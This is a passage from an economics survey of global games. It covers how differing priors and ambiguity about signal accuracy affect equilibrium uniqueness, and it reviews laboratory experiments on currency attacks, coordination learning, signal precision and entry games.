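Suppose that each player gains 1 if both switch, a player who switches alone loses 2, and a tenth of messages get lost. By Grafenhofer and Kuhle's equations, these equilibria exist if the reports are wrong less than about 18% of the time, with one equilibrium for every number of messages at which the players might agree to start switching. More accurate private information therefore restores several equilibria, even though nothing is public. They prove this for a coordination game, and the argument depends on both players wanting to predict each other in order to match.

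### Differing priors and unknown accuracy

By contrast, Kuhle shows that enough open disagreement about θ leaves one threshold equilibrium in the game of regime change, however accurate the private signals are. He then adds three kinds of public signal: one of fixed accuracy, a market price, and a signal of how many people are attacking. More disagreement favours uniqueness in all three settings, whereas more accurate private signals favour uniqueness in some and several equilibria in others. The regime change game has strategic complements, and Kuhle's uniqueness condition does not carry over directly to substitutes.

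Players may also not know how accurate their signals are. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, assumes that they consider a range of possible accuracies and judge each action by its worst case. In his opening example, each investor gains 2 if a project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The state is good with probability one half, and the project succeeds only if the state is good and more than two thirds of the players invest. Without signals, there is an equilibrium in which everyone invests and another in which nobody does.

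Now each player receives a signal that is correct with an unknown probability between 1/2 and 1. A player with a bad signal fears that it is accurate and the state is bad. A player with a good signal fears that signals are worthless, in which case half the others have bad signals and will not invest. In both cases the worst outcome of investing is a loss, so nobody invests.

Ui shows that, in global games with complements, ambiguity about the accuracy of private signals favours whichever action has a certain payoff. More ambiguous signals therefore make a currency attack less likely, because not attacking is safe, but make lenders more likely to refuse to renew a firm's debt, because withdrawing is safe. Ambiguity can also leave a single equilibrium where signals known to be inaccurate would allow several.

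These effects reinforce each other because one player's caution gives the others more reason to be cautious. In the entry game, staying out is also the safe action, but a firm that expects its rivals to be cautious has more reason to enter.

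## What laboratory subjects do with private signals

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs and the size of the signal errors, tell the subjects both, and compare their choices with the theory. Most of these experiments use strategic complements, where private signals should lead to a single cutoff.

### Currency attacks by groups of fifteen

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, had groups of 15 students play a currency-attack game and found only small differences in behavior between public and private information. According to an earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona chose between a safe action and a risky one, which represented attacking. The safe action paid 20 points in one half of each session and 50 in the other. The risky action paid θ points if enough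 of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The state θ was drawn uniformly from 10 to 90, and fewer attackers were needed when θ was higher.

Everyone saw θ in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of it. The students made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds and learned the results after every round. Average earnings ranged from €14 to €22 across sessions.

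About 92% of the time, a student's ten choices in a round were consistent with a cutoff and included no dominated action. This share was about the same with public and private information. The next table compares the theory's predictions with the average cutoffs of students new to the game.

| Safe payment | Attackers needed at θ = 50 | Predicted cutoff, private signals | Measured cutoff, private signals | Measured cutoff, public information |
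|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 of 15 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 8 of 15 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 5 of 15 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 8 of 15 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

With private signals, the cutoffs moved in the predicted direction whenever the payoffs changed. They were close to the predicted values when the safe payment was 20, but students attacked more readily than predicted when it was 50. Earlier play also affected behavior, although it does not affect the equilibrium. With a safe payment of 20, attacks succeeded at states about 5 points lower if the group had already played with a payment of 50.

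The sessions with public information are harder to reconcile with the usual case for global games, because the students coordinated on one outcome without private signals. When everyone sees θ, attacking and not attacking are both equilibria at every θ from the safe payment up to about 75. Outcomes could therefore have varied widely, but most groups quickly settled on a cutoff and kept to it. In 24 of 26 cases, a single point separated the states where attacks failed from those where they succeeded. Public information made successful attacks about 3 percentage points more likely, but no harder to predict.

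### Learning instead of deletion

Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, designed a two-player game that can be solved in only four rounds of deleting dominated actions. A safe action paid X, which was 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. A risky action paid 80 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise. Each player received one of five possible signals about X. The risky action is dominated at the two highest signals, and deletion then rules it out at each lower signal in turn, so players should always choose the safe action.

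Across all versions of the experiment, 176 students played for 50 rounds in groups of eight, with a randomly chosen partner each round. At first, private signals made no significant difference. Students with the lowest signal took about 30 rounds to reach the predicted behaviour, and by the last few rounds they chose the risky action only 12% of the time. In sessions where both players knew X, students chose the risky action an average of 62% of the time over all rounds when X was 50.

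A second version reduced the payoff lost from mistakes but kept the belief at which a player is indifferent. In the worst state, the gains and losses from choosing the safe action were 40% as large as before. Four rounds of deletion still solve this game, yet only four of the eight groups with private signals learned to choose the safe action at the lowest signal. Two groups always chose the risky action there, and two were still divided.

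Nothing in the students' written comments suggested that they were deleting dominated strategies. They seem to have avoided the risky action after it earned them nothing. Learning can therefore replace deletion under complements if mistakes are costly enough. Under substitutes, Roy and Sabarwal's theorem guarantees this only if the game is dominance solvable.

### More accurate signals, lower cutoffs

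In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino (2020) varied the accuracy of the signals. They had 202 students at New York University play 50 rounds in fixed pairs. The state, θ, came from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. The risky action cost 18 tokens and paid θ if θ was at least 100, or if θ was positive and both players chose it. The safe action paid nothing.

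When both players know θ, they do best if both take the risky action whenever θ is above 18, but that action is risk dominant only when θ is above 36. With imprecise private signals, players should rely on the prior, which encourages the risky action, and use a low cutoff. As the signals become more precise, the prior matters less and the cutoff should rise towards 36. The table gives the measured cutoffs for the last 25 rounds. In some sessions, students also reported their beliefs about θ and their partner's choice.

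| Standard deviation of signal errors | Predicted cutoff | Measured cutoff | Measured cutoff when students reported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (θ known) | Several equilibria | 22.1 | Not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

About 93% of the students in the sessions without belief reports used a cutoff, allowing for a few exceptions. But their cutoffs were lowest when signals were most accurate, the opposite of the prediction. With a signal error of 1, students earned 34.5 tokens a round, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned by playing the equilibrium. A check with random partners gave similar results, which suggests that trust built up by playing with the same partner throughout does not explain them.

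The students estimated θ well, but their beliefs about their partners differed from the theory. They thought a partner was more likely to take the risky action than equilibrium play implies when signals were accurate, and less likely when signals were poor. Szkup and Trevino call these departures "sentiments". The beliefs were still close to how often partners actually took the risky action.

When signals are accurate, students might use low cutoffs because they have few chances to learn. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a student's partner uses a cutoff of 19.2. A student who cares only about average earnings then does best with a cutoff of about 20.8. Signals fall between these cutoffs only about once in a hundred rounds, so a pair could easily finish a session without discovering that their cutoffs were too low. This is the slow contagion that accurate signals produce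 in the investment game.

With the poorest signals, by contrast, the best reply to a partner with a cutoff of 40.7 is a cutoff of about 31. A student who sees 40 and plays safe gives up about 8 tokens on average. Signals near 40 are common, so this caution needs another explanation, perhaps a dislike of risk. The evidence on beliefs is also limited, since only 58 students reported them, including 16 with the poorest signals.

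Students departed even further from theory when they chose how accurate their signals would be. Szkup and Trevino return to this choice in *Selection through information acquisition in coordination games* (2026). *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025) compares a simple game with a version in which each person decides alone. Subjects bought too much information in both, but relied too heavily on their private information only in the game. This suggests that uncertainty about other people, and not just difficulty with probabilities, affects how people use their signals.

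### Entry games in the laboratory

Some experiments on "entry games" involve complements rather than substitutes. In Duffy and Ochs (2012), *Equilibrium selection in static and dynamic entry games*, entering pays only if enough others enter. The payoffs follow those of Heinemann and colleagues, with groups of 10 and a state θ that everyone knows. In some sessions, subjects had ten chances to enter and could see how many others had already entered. Their cutoffs were similar to those in the game with a single simultaneous choice, even though early entrants could reassure the rest and, in theory, everyone should enter whenever θ is above the safe payment.

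*“Betting on nature” or “betting on others”* (Chierchia, Nagel and Coricelli, 2018) tests strategic substitutes, but without private signals. At the University of Trento, 75 students played both a stag hunt and an entry game. In each, they chose between a safe payment and an option that paid either €15 or nothing. That option paid €15 in the stag hunt only if the partner also chose it, and in the entry game only if the partner did not. Students made one choice in each game for each of 19 safe payments between €1 and €15, and received no feedback until the end.

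A student with a cutoff takes the uncertain option when the safe payment is low and switches once, to the safe payment, as it rises. In the stag hunt, 42% of students switched exactly once, compared with 19% in the entry game. Students switched an average of 2.7 times in the stag hunt and 4 times in the entry game, where the most common number was three. A much larger share used cutoffs in the currency-attack experiment, but students there had only ten choices per round and learned from the results. The difference between the stag hunt and the entry game is more informative, because the same students played both under the same conditions.

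Randomising does not fully explain the students' choices in the entry game either. In the game's symmetric mixed equilibrium, a player takes the uncertain option with probability 1 − s/15 when the safe payment is s euros. A student who did this independently for each payment would switch about seven times on average. The students were more consistent than this, but less consistent than players with a cutoff.

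### Limited reasoning, sentiments and noise

Chierchia and colleagues explain the extra switches with a cognitive hierarchy, a model in which people reason only a few steps ahead. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players think everyone else is at level 0, so in either game they take the uncertain option when the safe payment is below €7.50. Level-2 players expect a mixture of level-0 and level-1 players.

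In the stag hunt, level-2 players have the same cutoff as level-1 players. In the entry game, level-2 players expect many others to take the uncertain option when the safe payment is below €7.50, and few to take it when the payment is higher. They therefore take the uncertain option below €3, play safe from €3 to €7.50, take the uncertain option again up to €12, and play safe above that. An observer could easily mistake these three switches for confusion, even though they come from careful reasoning.

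With a distribution of levels taken from earlier experiments, the model predicts an average of 3.9 switches in the entry game, almost exactly the students' actual average. But it overestimates the shares of students who switch once and three times, predicting about 33% and 37% when the actual shares were 19% and 25%.

Carelessness alone is a less convincing explanation. More frequent switching went with higher expected earnings in the entry game but lower ones in lotteries. Students also took longer to choose the uncertain option in the entry game than in the stag hunt. Nagel, Brovelli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural mechanisms mediating degrees of strategic uncertainty*, compared brain activity during lotteries and the two kinds of game. The regions that respond to risk in lotteries were also active in the games, and this activity varied with the level of strategic thinking. These results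 are consistent with people reasoning about others, but they do not show which strategies people use.

Limited reasoning may also explain the public-information sessions of the currency-attack experiment. Heinemann and colleagues found that the students' choices were close to the best reply to the belief that each other player attacks independently with probability 2/3. This belief gives cutoffs of 23.5, 40, 50 and 52, in the order of the table. Unlike the uniform belief over participation, it makes a turnout near two thirds much more likely than a very low or very high one. But the researchers chose 2/3 after seeing the data, and warned that this was not a fair test.

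Limited reasoning explains less well why more accurate signals lowered cutoffs. Szkup and Trevino could make it match their results only by letting the behaviour of level-0 players depend on accuracy, although such players are not supposed to think strategically. They also tried quantal response equilibrium, in which players correctly anticipate each other's behaviour but make mistakes, especially when a mistake reduces their payoff only slightly. No amount of noise in their choices produced the measured cutoffs for the two less accurate kinds of signal. One amount did for the most accurate kind, but it implied much more erratic choices than the students made.

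Sentiments fit the pattern better, but Szkup and Trevino introduced sentiments to explain that pattern and do not say where they come from. Their additional sessions support the idea that beliefs about the partner change with the accuracy of the signals. The sessions do not show that beliefs changed before behaviour did, because students would report the same beliefs if they had learned what their partners did.

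Under substitutes, expecting others to take the risky action should make people less willing to take it themselves. Two experiments without noisy signals are consistent with this. In *The differential impact of friendship on cooperative and competitive coordination*, people took the uncertain option more often with friends than with strangers in stag hunts, but less often in entry games. *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination* reports the same pattern for partners who seemed similar. People may expect someone like themselves to make the same choice, which would encourage them to take the uncertain option in a stag hunt but discourage them in an entry game.

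### Private signals under substitutes

An experiment by Ziegler uses private signals under both strategic complements and strategic substitutes, but a sender chooses the signals to influence the players. In theory, public signals are more persuasive under complements and private signals are more persuasive under substitutes. The results matched the first prediction, but public and private signals were equally persuasive under substitutes.

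None of these experiments gives players noisy private signals of a common state in a game with substitutes. They therefore do not test Morris and Shin's limits on how strong crowding can be before the threshold equilibrium or dominance solvability fails, or Hoffmann and Sabarwal's theorem for groups that mix complements and substitutes. They also do not test whether visitors to Karp and colleagues' bar stop using thresholds when crowding is severe, or whether firms enter in order of cost, as Harrison and Jara-Moroni's theorem predicts. The many switches in Chierchia and colleagues' entry game do not contradict these results, because the theorems concern private signals and the students in that experiment knew the payoffs exactly.

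Experimenters could adapt Szkup and Trevino's design to test whether a small cost advantage is enough for one of two firms to win the market. The test needs accurate signals, but with such signals each step of deleting dominated strategies moves the firms' cutoffs only slightly. If subjects learn from results instead of reasoning through these steps, 50 rounds may be too few for the lower-cost firm to displace a rival that already expects to enter.
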